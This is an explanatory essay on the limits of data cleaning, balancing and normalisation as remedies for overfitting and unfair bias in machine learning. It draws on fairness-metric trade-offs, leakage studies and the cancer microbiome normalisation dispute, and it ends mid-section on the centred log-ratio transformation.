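# Can a dataset be cleaned well enough to prevent overfitting and bias? The limits of data normalisation as a fairness measure

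## What does cleaning a dataset mean, and what is it meant to prevent?

Data cleaning means correcting, completing and reorganising a set of records before anyone draws conclusions from it. In machine learning, it happens before a computer works out rules from past examples. Those rules form a predictive model, and lenders, courts, hospitals and welfare offices now act on such models. People who build them often expect a well-cleaned dataset to produce a model that does as well on new cases as it did on old ones, and that does not treat people worse because of their race, sex or nationality.

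Some of this hope is now law in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the data rules in the AI Act, as amended in July 2026. Data used for high-risk systems must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", and developers must look for biases and take measures against the ones they find. The rules list "cleaning" among data-preparation tasks, along with labelling and aggregation.

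### Features, labels and overfitting

A dataset for prediction is usually a table in which each row is a case, such as a loan applicant. Most columns hold features, the facts a model may use, such as income or years in the current job. One column holds the label, the outcome the model should predict, which in this example is whether the applicant repaid. Training means looking for a rule that predicts the label from the features with few mistakes.

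*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes how developers usually split a dataset. They fit the model on a training set, use a validation set to choose between versions of it, and hold back a test set until the end. Holding back rows lets them check for overfitting, which means learning patterns that hold in the training sample but not in new cases. For example, if a training set includes only a few applicants born on a Tuesday, and by chance most of them defaulted, a flexible enough model will predict a higher risk for new applicants born on a Tuesday. It will perform very well on the training rows and worse on the test rows, and developers can detect the overfitting from that difference.

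Overfitting and unfairness are separate problems, but reducing unfairness can increase the risk of overfitting. In the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that a model fitted to everyone at once tends to generalise from the majority and so makes more mistakes about minorities. A more complex model could reduce those mistakes by learning the minority's own patterns, but it also fits noise more easily.

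Race, sex and nationality are protected attributes, which means that discrimination based on them is restricted. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that discrimination law specifies the protected attributes in areas such as employment, credit and housing. Elsewhere, developers have to decide which characteristics count. A dataset may also contain proxies, which are features that reveal a protected attribute indirectly, as a postcode can reveal race.

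### What people do to data

"Cleaning" has no agreed boundary, so a wider word is useful: preprocessing, which covers any change to data before a model trains on it.

The least controversial kind of cleaning is repairing errors. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) lists 35 types of error in tables and sorts them into missing, incorrect and redundant data. Its made-up staff database has a salary of minus 65,000, one employee entered twice under two spellings of her name, and blank phone numbers. Some gaps are harder to spot because someone typed "Unknown" or -99 instead of leaving the field blank. Handling gaps is a separate operation, in which the analyst either enters an estimate, often the column average, or drops the row.

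Normalisation means putting values on a common scale, or removing differences between batches or groups, by a fixed rule. In an example from the guide to the data rules by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, a European firm takes over a Japanese one, and the salary column now mixes euros with yen. Batch correction applies the same idea to measurements from different sources. If one hospital's scanner produces brighter images than another's, the analyst adjusts the brightness of both sets to match.

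Other operations change which records and columns are used, or how much each record counts. Balancing adds, drops or reweights rows until groups or outcomes appear in the proportions the analyst wants. Reweighing, one such method, weights records so that group and outcome are statistically independent. Deleting columns usually means removing race or sex. Filtering removes whole records that fail some test, and is the main tool for text data.

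Even simple repair takes judgement. Bhadauria and colleagues treat outliers and bias as "error indicators", patterns that hint at a mistake without proving one. In their staff table, the head of security's salary of 205,000 is correct, although the other plausible salaries lie between 40,000 and 68,600. *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (2026) reports that people in different roles and at different levels of seniority flagged formatting differences as errors even when the meaning was the same. It also warns that cleaning can remove valid but unusual records, and that auditors have trouble reconstructing these removals afterwards.

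*Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) describes three ways to make a model fairer. Preprocessing changes the data before training, a second approach builds a fairness goal into what the model optimises during training, and postprocessing adjusts a finished model's decisions, usually with a separate threshold for each group. Preprocessing is appealing largely because it works with any kind of model. Postprocessing needs only the predictions and each person's group, so it works even when the model's inner workings are secret. Changing the training requires access to the training procedure, but it is the only approach that gives direct control over what the model optimises, so anyone who cleans a dataset and passes it on gives up that control.

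### Three meanings of "bias"

Whether cleaning can remove bias depends on the kind of bias. Suresh and Guttag tell a story about two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a hiring model that rarely picks women, but collecting more records of women doesn't help, because the labels are people's ratings of candidates and the new ratings carry the same prejudice.

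The colleague's problem was measurement error, in which the recorded value differs systematically from the thing it stands for. It does most harm when the error is larger for one group. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of credit histories that count only loans from formal banks. Immigrant communities have historically relied more on informal lending, so these records understate their history of repayment. Measurement error in the outcome column is called label bias, and it makes the model learn to predict the wrong thing. Cleaning could in principle fix this if a better measurement exists, but often none does. Models of reoffending train on arrests, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Cleaning the arrest data cannot recover the offences that never led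 to an arrest.

The smile detector's problem was a skewed sample. Preprocessing is most likely to work on this kind of problem, since collecting more data or giving the scarce group more weight can restore the proportions. But weighting can't help if the dataset has no examples of a group. A bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, so if it never lent to a certain kind of applicant, it has no repayment records for them to weight.

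In the remaining, more awkward sense, a dataset is biased when it accurately records an unequal world. In 2018 women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives, and a dataset with that figure contains no mistake. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias and write that it "may not have technical solutions at all". *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adds that the word "bias" assumes the groups would be equal but for some injustice, so someone who thinks the differences are legitimate will consider the dataset sound.

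People who agree that the inequality is unjust can still disagree about whether the data should show it. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues that the prediction model should record the inequality accurately and that the decision rule should correct for it. If women have worse chances of finding new work, an employment office needs to know that in order to help them. Cleaning corrects errors in the data, such as a mistyped salary. Editing out the inequality may serve a good purpose, but it makes a true record false.

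### A hundred people

A small example shows what fairness measures count. A model predicts an outcome, such as repaying a loan or being arrested again, for 50 people in group A and 50 in group B. People who have the outcome are called positives. Group A has 30 positives and group B has 10, so their base rates (the share of each group that is positive) are 60% and 20%. In each group, the model finds 80% of the positives, and 80% of its positive predictions are right.

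| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 |
| Actual positives | 30 | 10 |
| Actual negatives | 20 | 40 |
| Positive predictions | 30 | 10 |
| of which right (true positives) | 24 | 8 |
| of which wrong (false positives) | 6 | 2 |
| Positives the model misses | 6 | 2 |

Four measures come up again and again in this field:

- Demographic parity asks for equal rates of positive predictions. The model fails it, with 60% in A and 20% in B.
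- Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates (TPR, the share of actual positives that the model finds). Both are 80%, so it holds.
- Predictive parity asks that a positive prediction be right equally often in each group. It holds too, again at 80%.
- Equalised odds asks for equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates (FPR, the share of actual negatives that the model wrongly marks positive). It fails, because the false positive rate is 6 out of 20 in A, or 30%, and 2 out of 40 in B, or 5%.

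So a person in group A who does not have the outcome is six times as likely to get a false positive as such a person in group B. The model performs no worse for group A on the other measures. The gap follows algebraically from the base rates.

Write p for the base rate, n for the size of the group and PPV for the share of positive predictions that are right. The group has pn positives, and the model finds TPR × pn of them. Each of those true positives comes with (1−PPV)/PPV false ones; at a PPV of 80%, that is one false positive for every four true ones. Divide the false positives by the (1−p)n negatives, and n cancels:

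FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate (FPR) is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. Chouldechova published the relation in slightly different notation. If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups and p differs, FPR must also differ, unless the model's positive predictions are never wrong, which makes the middle factor zero.

A developer can still choose which measure is unequal between the groups. Lowering A's false positive rate to 5% at the same PPV limits the model to one false positive and four true positives there, so it misses 26 of A's 30 positives. Raising B's rate to 30% while still finding 8 positives means wrongly marking 12 people, so only 40% of the model's positive predictions in B are right. Demographic parity also forces errors. A model that picks 20 people from each group must miss at least 10 positives in A and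 wrongly pick at least 10 people in B, however good it is.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova's interest came from a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data Chouldechova analysed, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given that gap, a tool that was fair by Northpointe's measure could not also be fair by ProPublica's.

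Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions. A score of 70% should mean a 70% chance of a positive outcome in each group, people who turn out positive should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to judges and loan officers as much as to software.

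Demographic parity and equalised odds clash for an even simpler reason, which Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, work through with an invented mortgage lender. Of 6,000 experienced workers 2,000 repay, and of 2,000 young workers 200 do. In their worked case the lender's model satisfies both measures. It manages this by picking 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of the people who would not, in both groups, and a lottery would do as well. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace such conflicts back to research on fair educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They show that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of three broad notions of fairness: the same spread of scores in each group, the same spread among people with the same outcome,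 and the same meaning for a given score. (The model in the example passes two measures only because equal opportunity is half of equalised odds.)

Cleaning does not resolve this conflict. Repairing errors may shrink it by showing that the true base rates are closer than the recorded ones. If the true rates differ, an analyst can equalise them in the training data, but they will still differ among the people the model later judges.

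How much this matters in practice is disputed. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that hardly anyone needs exact equality. If developers accept differences of up to five percentage points in false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV, many combinations of the three become possible as long as the base rates are less than 20 points apart. They say gaps of 10 to 15 points are common, and the COMPAS gap is 12. Chouldechova had already found that allowing a small difference in PPV makes a wide range of error rates possible for COMPAS.

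This is a good reply for moderate gaps, but it does not work for the hundred people, whose base rates are 40 points apart. If group A stays as it is and B's TPR and PPV each move five points in the most helpful direction, B's false positive rate rises from 5% to about 7%, against 30% in A. Bell and colleagues also tested five real datasets, with more mixed results. They used the true outcomes to check whether any selection of people would meet all the limits, so even where one exists, a trained model might not be able to find it. For an employment task split by sex, with a gap of about 4 points, the limits could be met at any selection size. For a German exam in Ukraine, with an 18-point gap between rural and urban pupils, they could not be met at any size. In a Bangladeshi diabetes dataset with a 45-point gap between women and men, they could be met only by selecting 5 to 10% of the patients.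 At the 70% precision used in the test, a selection of that size finds at most about one in nine of the people with the disease.

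## Can cleaning the data stop a model from overfitting?

Cleaning removes mistakes, but a model can overfit a dataset that has none, because every sample has accidental patterns and a flexible model learns them.

Suppose a table has 1,000 records and 10,000 features. Every value is correct, and each label is a fair coin flip unrelated to any feature. An analyst tests each feature for a correlation with the label and keeps those that pass at the usual 5% level. About one in twenty passes by chance, which leaves about 500. Each has a correlation of only about 0.07 with the label, but the analyst puts them on a common scale and adds them up, each in the direction that happened to match the label. The correlations sum to about 37, while the random scatter of the total is about 22 (the square root of 500). The total therefore classifies roughly 95% of these records correctly, but only about half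 of new ones.

There is nothing to clean here, but more rows and a more cautious learner both help. With 100,000 records, about 500 features still pass the test, but their links with the label are ten times weaker, and the same rule gets only about 57% of its training records right. If the analyst instead keeps only features whose link would arise by chance once in 200,000 tries, there is about a 5% chance that any get through.

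### Patterns that do not fade with more data

Adding data averages out chance patterns, but not patterns that come from the habits of the people who made the dataset. SNLI, a language dataset, has about 550,000 pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) count 2,368 training pairs with the word "nobody" that are labelled "contradiction" and 13 that aren't. Presumably people who had to write a contradicting sentence often used that word. This is a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the dataset but isn't a sound basis for prediction.

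Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a task that needs real understanding of language, no single word should give any information about the label. "Amazing" is more common in good film reviews than in bad ones, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. A dataset meets their standard if every label is equally likely given any single word. Later literature calls such a dataset "competent".

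In their model of how datasets fall short, a writer draws examples from a perfectly balanced source, but when "amazing" turns up with a negative label, the writer rejects the example with probability r and draws again. The share of "amazing" examples with a positive label is then 1/(2−r) instead of one half. If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. Among 100 examples with the word, that is about half a standard error away from an even split, which is too small to notice. Among 10,000, it is more than five standard errors away. The bias is the same size in both cases, but a statistician can detect it more reliably in the larger dataset, and so can a model trained to predict the label.

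Models do learn these links. Gardner and colleagues gave trained models single words as input. On SNLI, words strongly linked to a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than weakly linked words did. On a dataset about a hundred times smaller, the difference was 2 points. They acknowledge that single words are unusual inputs, so the results may not carry over to full sentences.

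One repair is to edit examples slightly and relabel them. According to one analysis, this works only if the edits change the label about half the time. Edits to a set of yes/no questions changed the label in roughly 43% of cases, and nearly all the links between single words and labels disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the links in the edited reviews were about as strong as before.

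### Too little balancing and too much

Other dataset builders remove examples. In adversarial filtering, they run a model over the dataset and drop whatever it solves easily, because they suspect easy examples contain giveaways. Others add examples. The second version of a well-known set of questions about pictures pairs each question with another picture that changes the answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, call all these methods balancing and argue that balancing can't remove every spurious correlation and still leave a model something to learn.

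They start with a tiny training set for telling positive from negative remarks:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set is competent in the sense above. A model could label all four phrases correctly by learning what "not" does or by memorising the phrases, and training does not favour either method. The memorising model labels "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good", and it can only guess the label for "good" on its own.

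So the builder must balance pairs of words as well. Schwartz and Stanovsky use the example of XOR, a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose output is 1 when the inputs differ. Neither input alone predicts the output, but the two together determine it. To balance the pairs, the builder has to add each of the four possible rows again with the opposite output. Every row then appears with both answers, and no learner can beat guessing. Likewise, if the longest document has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes any connection between text and label. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that adversarial filtering moves toward the same result, because a stronger filtering model solves, and so removes, more of the examples, and a perfect one would leave only examples without any pattern.

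The toy examples are correct, and "not good" does mean bad. But whether a link is spurious depends on what the words mean, and a procedure that balances every phrase up to some length ignores meaning. We therefore can't expect a mechanical rule to remove all spurious correlations. Partial balancing is still useful. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that it removes some spurious correlations, can make models generalise better and, when it shrinks the dataset, reduces the compute needed for training.

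They also doubt that full balancing would be desirable. People rely on defaults, such as assuming that a person is happy to receive a gift, and a model that had unlearned every default would be worse at understanding language. They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between jobs and gender, which they do want the model to lose, though they expect balancing to be as incomplete there as elsewhere.

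In 2022, Schwartz and Stanovsky cited rising benchmark scores as evidence that models keep getting round the filters. On HellaSwag, a filtered test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, the first models scored 47% and later ones 93%. Scores rose from 47% to 94% on ReCoRD, a reading test, and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Each rise took a year or two. These scores are weak evidence for their thesis, however, because they would rise in the same way whether models were exploiting subtler giveaways or understanding more language. Since then, general-purpose models have largely solved many much harder tests, and developers now seldom train a separate model on each dataset, a change that Schwartz and Stanovsky had recommended.

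### Is there a point in between?

Schwartz and Stanovsky left open whether some degree of balancing removes the spurious correlations and keeps the signal. Serrano and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They weighted every training example, aiming to give thousands of words at once (3,866 for SNLI) an even spread of labels, and trained new models on the weighted data. The average distance from an even spread fell from 0.057 to 0.040 on SNLI, from 0.042 to 0.012 on a set of question-and-answer pairs and from 0.154 to 0.047 on a set of possibly duplicate questions. On a fourth dataset, which was nearly even to begin with, the weights made the spread less even.

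They then compared each model's accuracy on examples where a word came with its usual label and examples where it didn't. A model that had not learned the bias should do equally well on both. On SNLI and the duplicate questions, the models still did better on the usual pairings, by a margin that would occur by chance less than once in 80,000 tries. On the question-and-answer pairs, pretrained models showed no clear bias after the reweighting, but it was doubtful that they had been biased before it. Models trained from scratch on the same weighted data were strongly biased on all three datasets.

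A likely reason is that the reweighting made the labels of word pairs less even, as in the four-phrase example. Serrano and colleagues found this when they looked at 200 random pairs in each dataset. On SNLI, the average gap roughly doubled, from 0.059 to 0.122. The experiment covers only one method, on short English texts, and its test measures how sure one can be that some bias remains, not how much. Evidence of bias was weaker after reweighting in most cases, but they found no setting that removed the bias, and they conclude that changing the training data may not be enough.

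Balancing does better when the builder knows which correlation is spurious. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) describes training on equal numbers from each group as simple and effective, but this requires group labels, which are often missing. Even with labels, the result depends on how the correlation arose. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) works out conditions under which balancing produces a fair or robust model. In many cases, balanced data differ from data with only the unwanted dependence removed, and balancing can interfere with regularisation, the usual penalty on complexity that developers use against overfitting. A middle point exists for some known correlations in some datasets, but so far no general procedure finds it.

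### When cleaning hides the overfitting

Developers detect overfitting by testing a model on rows held back from training, and careless cleaning can spoil that check. In the coin-flip example, suppose the analyst picks the 500 lucky features using all 1,000 records and only then sets 200 aside for testing. The features were lucky on those 200 rows too, so the rule also scores about 95% on the test, and the analyst can't tell from the score that the rule was fitted to noise. This is called leakage, which means that the model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use.

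*Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* re-examines a model that predicted early births from gene activity in the mother's blood, and finds that the original researchers had probably chosen their genes using the whole dataset. The re-examiners report that they made the same mistake in an earlier version, until a reviewer caught it.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage in 294 papers in total. They sort it into eight types. Four concern the split between training and test data: having no test set, preprocessing the training and test data together, selecting features using both, and leaving duplicates that appear in both. The other four are using features the model could not legitimately have (such as a blood-pressure drug as a predictor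 of high blood pressure), training on data from after the test period, using test cases that are not independent of the training cases, and using a test set that does not represent the population of interest. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the pair's running list, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by its last update in May 2024. They guess in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that this is a vast underestimate.

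Their own case study examined four papers on predicting civil wars, which had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old method. All four had leakage, and without it the complex models were not substantively better. In three of the papers, the leakage came from cleaning. One team had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and two others had wrongly reused a dataset with the gaps already filled.

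The damage varies enormously from step to step. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compares the same models on the same splits of eight datasets, with and without each mistake. It measures AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A point in this table is 0.01 AUROC.

| Mistake made before the split | Average rise in test AUROC |
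|---|---|
| Computing the common scale on all rows | −0.01 points |
| Filling gaps with the median of all rows | −0.11 points |
| Copying a fifth of the test rows into training | +1.52 points |
| Choosing among added noise features | +1.93 points |
| Replacing each category with its average outcome | +2.42 points |

Computing the scale on the full dataset made almost no difference, although the best-known warning is never to do it. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found the same on 2,047 datasets, where scaling before the split changed AUROC by 0.000 on average. The average of a column gives almost no information about whether a particular patient is ill. The harmful mistakes are using the test rows' outcomes and including the test rows in training. Filling in missing values could also leak outcomes, if the method estimates each value from the rest of the row, including the outcome.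 Normalisation that separates records by outcome can do far more harm, as in a much-cited study of microbes in cancers.

Some of the mistakes Roth measured had nothing to do with cleaning. For example, choosing the best of ten model versions by their test scores raised AUROC by about 4 points on average, and AUROC rose in 92% of the datasets.

Duplicates are the one problem here that ordinary cleaning solves, and how much harm they do depends on the algorithm. In Sharma's runs, the copied rows raised the score of random forests, which combine many decision trees, by 2.55 points, and that of logistic regression by 0.65. Across the six algorithms Roth tested, the effect grew with the ability to memorise single rows. It was smallest for a simple probability model and largest for unrestricted decision trees. Balancing the classes by copying rare cases before the split also creates duplicates,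 which end up in both the training and test sets. In Roth's tests, this oversampling inflated AUROC by about 25 points with 50 rows and 7 points with 2,000.

Removing exact copies is not always enough to prevent leakage, because ten brain-scan slices from one patient are ten different images. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* cites an experiment in which a model reached 94% accuracy when slices from the same people appeared in both the training and test data, and 66% when they did not. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* covers 95 papers on diagnosis from brain waves and reports a median best accuracy of 97% for methods with leakage and 86% for methods without. The two groups of methods come from different studies, so other differences may explain part of that gap.

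Some fields seem to do better. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage, but it judged them by their written methods, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that leakage can occur in code that a paper's readers never see. The standard precaution takes little effort. Researchers remove duplicates, keep each person's records together when they split the data, and then use only the training rows to calculate scales, fill in missing values and choose features.

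### Overfitting one group more than another

The check on held-back rows usually gives one score for everybody, but overfitting can fall mostly on one group, which makes it a fairness problem. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a model's error in each group into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. Bias, in a narrow statistical sense, is the additional error that a typical model of the chosen kind makes, for instance because a straight line can't follow a curve. Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample instead of another. Overfitting shows up mainly as variance.

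If N, B and V stand for the three parts and the subscripts for two groups, the gap in error between the groups is

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

A model's error can differ between groups because of variance, bias or noise, and each has a different remedy. A small group usually has high variance because the model has few examples of it, and adding examples reduces the variance. A difference in bias calls for a more flexible model. If the noise differs, neither more examples nor a more flexible model will close the gap, and the developer has to measure something new about people or accept that the model will be less accurate for some of them. Cleaning can reduce noise caused by errors such as typing mistakes, but it adds no rows, and dropping incomplete records removes some.

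Chen and colleagues tested the effect of more training data on a model that used US census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The model missed a larger share of high earners among women than among men, and that gap fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. They projected that even with unlimited records, a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain, and the gap in false positives would stay at about 8 points, roughly where it already was.

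Some of the rest seems to be noise. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the high-earning women and 46% of the high-earning men. One possible reason is that the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, a finer breakdown of managerial jobs would help, but another 10,000 rows of the same kind would not.

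Small groups don't always fare worst. In one of their other two datasets, used to predict deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, white patients were the largest group but did not have the best accuracy, and Hispanic patients, only 3.4% of the total, had the lowest error. In the other, used to predict book ratings from the text of reviews, the error was larger for female authors than for male ones (0.358 against 0.224), and their projection suggested that more reviews of women's books might remove the gap entirely.

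These projections extend curves fitted to smaller samples, so they are forecasts, not results of collecting more data. Chen and colleagues also set aside label bias, which more records do not fix, as in Suresh and Guttag's hiring model. If the labels are sound, though, they make a strong case for spending money on data, because extra rows can shrink a gap without making the model worse for anyone.

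### Data from somewhere else

All of this assumes that the new rows come from the same source as the old ones. Often the only extra data available are from another hospital, and adding them can make the model worse. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained models to find diseases on chest X-rays from four public collections. They compared models trained on one collection with models trained on that collection plus a second, and tested all of them on both. For each model they recorded the lowest accuracy across four groups, the sick and healthy patients at each of the two hospitals. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this figure in 47 of 108 settings (43%), although the test included patients from that hospital.

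The cause was a new spurious correlation. Pneumonia was present in 6.8% of one collection's images and 1.3% of another's, so in the merged data, knowing the hospital helps to predict the disease. Hospitals are also easy to recognise, since a model could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 bad cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the hospital and fell for the rest.

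Adding more data helps only up to a point. In a simulation with medical images, *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) kept the number of positive examples at 100 and linked them to one hospital source. Adding negative examples made the model rely less on the hospital source, but its accuracy fell again when there was a very large surplus of them.

Compton and colleagues then balanced the merged X-rays by removing images from one hospital until both had the same share of sick patients. This improved results in 45 of the 47 settings where adding the second hospital's images had done harm, but in only 33 of those did the balanced data beat the original hospital's data alone. In 26 of the 61 settings where the second hospital's images had helped, balancing lowered the worst-performing group's accuracy, probably because it removed images the model needed.

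## Can ordinary cleaning and normalisation make a model worse or less fair?

When Compton and colleagues merged X-rays from two hospitals, the hospital each X-ray came from became a clue to the diagnosis. The usual remedy is to normalise the data so that every record looks as if it came from the same place. A well-known study of microbes in tumours did this, but its critics found that the normalised data contained clues to the diagnosis that the raw data lacked.

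### Microbes in tumours

In a 2020 *Nature* article, *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues reported that most major types of cancer have their own mix of microbes. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic sequences from 33 types of cancer. Sequencing a tumour produces short fragments of DNA sequence, called reads, from the patient and from any microbes present. The team took the reads that had not matched the human genome and used a program called Kraken to match them with known microbes. This produced a table of read counts for 17,625 samples and 1,993 genera (groups of related species). Classifiers trained on a normalised version of the table could tell one cancer from the others, most with 95 to 100% accuracy. The microbial signatures also appeared in blood, so a blood test for cancer seemed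 possible, and the study was key to the founding of a start-up called Micronoma.

The samples came from many hospitals and several sequencing centres, whose different equipment and procedures leave traces in the data called batch effects. To remove these, the team normalised the data in two steps. First, a method called voom put the counts on a common logarithmic scale. Then supervised normalisation estimated how much each unwanted variable, such as the hospital, had shifted the values, and subtracted the shift. It is called "supervised" because the analyst also names a biological variable whose differences the method should preserve.

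Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, were suspicious because the classifiers relied on organisms that made no sense in a human body, so they compared the tables from before and after normalisation. The most important organism for recognising adrenal cancer was *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp. In the raw table, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no reads from this virus, and the remaining one had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. A classifier that splits the samples at this number finds 90% of the adrenal tumours and wrongly flags 0.4% of all samples. Only about half of the flagged samples are adrenal, because adrenal tumours are so rare here, but that is still remarkable given that the raw table contained only two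 reads from the virus.

Other cancers showed the same pattern. All 906 head and neck samples had zero reads from the virus *Mulikevirus*, yet after normalisation nearly all the tumours had higher values than the normal tissue. In one kind of kidney cancer, 85 of 92 samples had no reads from a certain bacterium and the other seven had one each, but the normalised values separated tumours from normal tissue almost perfectly.

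Gihawi and colleagues tested how much classifiers could learn from such values alone. They selected 66 genera and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero, then ran the original team's code on the corresponding normalised values. The typical classifier found 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, the new classifier did as well as the published one or better.

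The raw counts were also unreliable, because the microbe database included unfinished bacterial genomes, some containing stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial, and left out the human genome itself. Human reads that slipped through the first filter could therefore only match a microbe. In bladder cancer samples, the original table had an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, whereas Gihawi and colleagues found 36. When they reproduced the error for a single tumour, about 1.4 million pairs of reads matched a database of only *Streptococcus* genomes, and 10,792 still matched *Streptococcus* after they added the human genome. So ordinary cleaning, which should have removed the human reads, had failed before the normalisation began.

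### Did the normaliser know the cancer type?

The team had named sample type (tumour, blood or normal tissue) as the variable to preserve, and did not give the normaliser the cancer type. In the blog post *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses*, gtonkinhill (2023) first assumed that the team had named cancer type, and that the method had produced the strange values when it added that information to the data. This would have been leakage, since a model diagnosing a new patient wouldn't have that information. gtonkinhill corrected the post after one of the original researchers objected.

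Cancer type could still get into the normalised data indirectly. The post simulates 200 samples from four batches, with a made-up disease that didn't affect the microbes. When the disease was spread at random across the batches, normalisation removed the batch effects and added nothing visible, but when it was concentrated in two batches, the normalised samples grouped by disease. The method has to divide each difference between the unwanted variable (here, batch) and the protected one (disease). If the two are correlated, it can attribute some of the batch effect to the disease and leave it in the data.

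That simulation protected the disease itself, which the cancer team had not done, so it doesn't reproduce their error. But sample type was also linked to the hospitals, and gtonkinhill concluded that the method might have exaggerated differences between tumours and normal tissue. The original team conceded a related point in its formal reply, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). Correcting for hospital and sequencing centre could in theory have brought in information about the cancer, because cancer types were unevenly spread over both.

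They argue that this made little practical difference. They trained classifiers on the raw and the normalised counts from each sequencing centre separately, so that there were no differences between centres to correct. The two versions gave equivalent AUROCs and relied on similar microbes. They also found human sequences in only about 1% of the genomes in the original database, and removing every affected genus made no difference to the classifiers. They then ran their critics' own stricter pipeline on all 15,512 samples still available. After a newer kind of batch correction, a model could tell 24 cancers apart with a balanced accuracy (the average of how well it recognises each type and how well it rejects the others) of about 83%.

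The comparison within centres is good evidence that the classifiers did not need the normalisation to score well, but weaker evidence that they had detected microbes. If most of the raw counts were human DNA misclassified as microbial, a classifier trained on them could score well for reasons unrelated to bacteria. Samples sequenced at one centre also came from different hospitals and different parts of the body, as gtonkinhill pointed out about the Harvard samples. These differences matter more because, according to the blog post, human DNA probably could not explain all of the signal.

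### Can an empty column be informative?

Austin and Korem, who co-wrote that reply, later made a more general objection. Gihawi and colleagues had treated a column of zeros becoming predictive after normalisation as proof of an error. *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* (Austin and Korem, 2025) shows that this can happen without any leakage.

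Their example is the centred log-ratio, a common way to normalise microbe data. The total number of reads in a sample depends partly on the sequencing, so analysts care about each microbe's share relative to the others. If x is the share of one microbe and g is the geometric mean of all the shares in the same sample, the transformed value is

clr(x) = ln(x / g)

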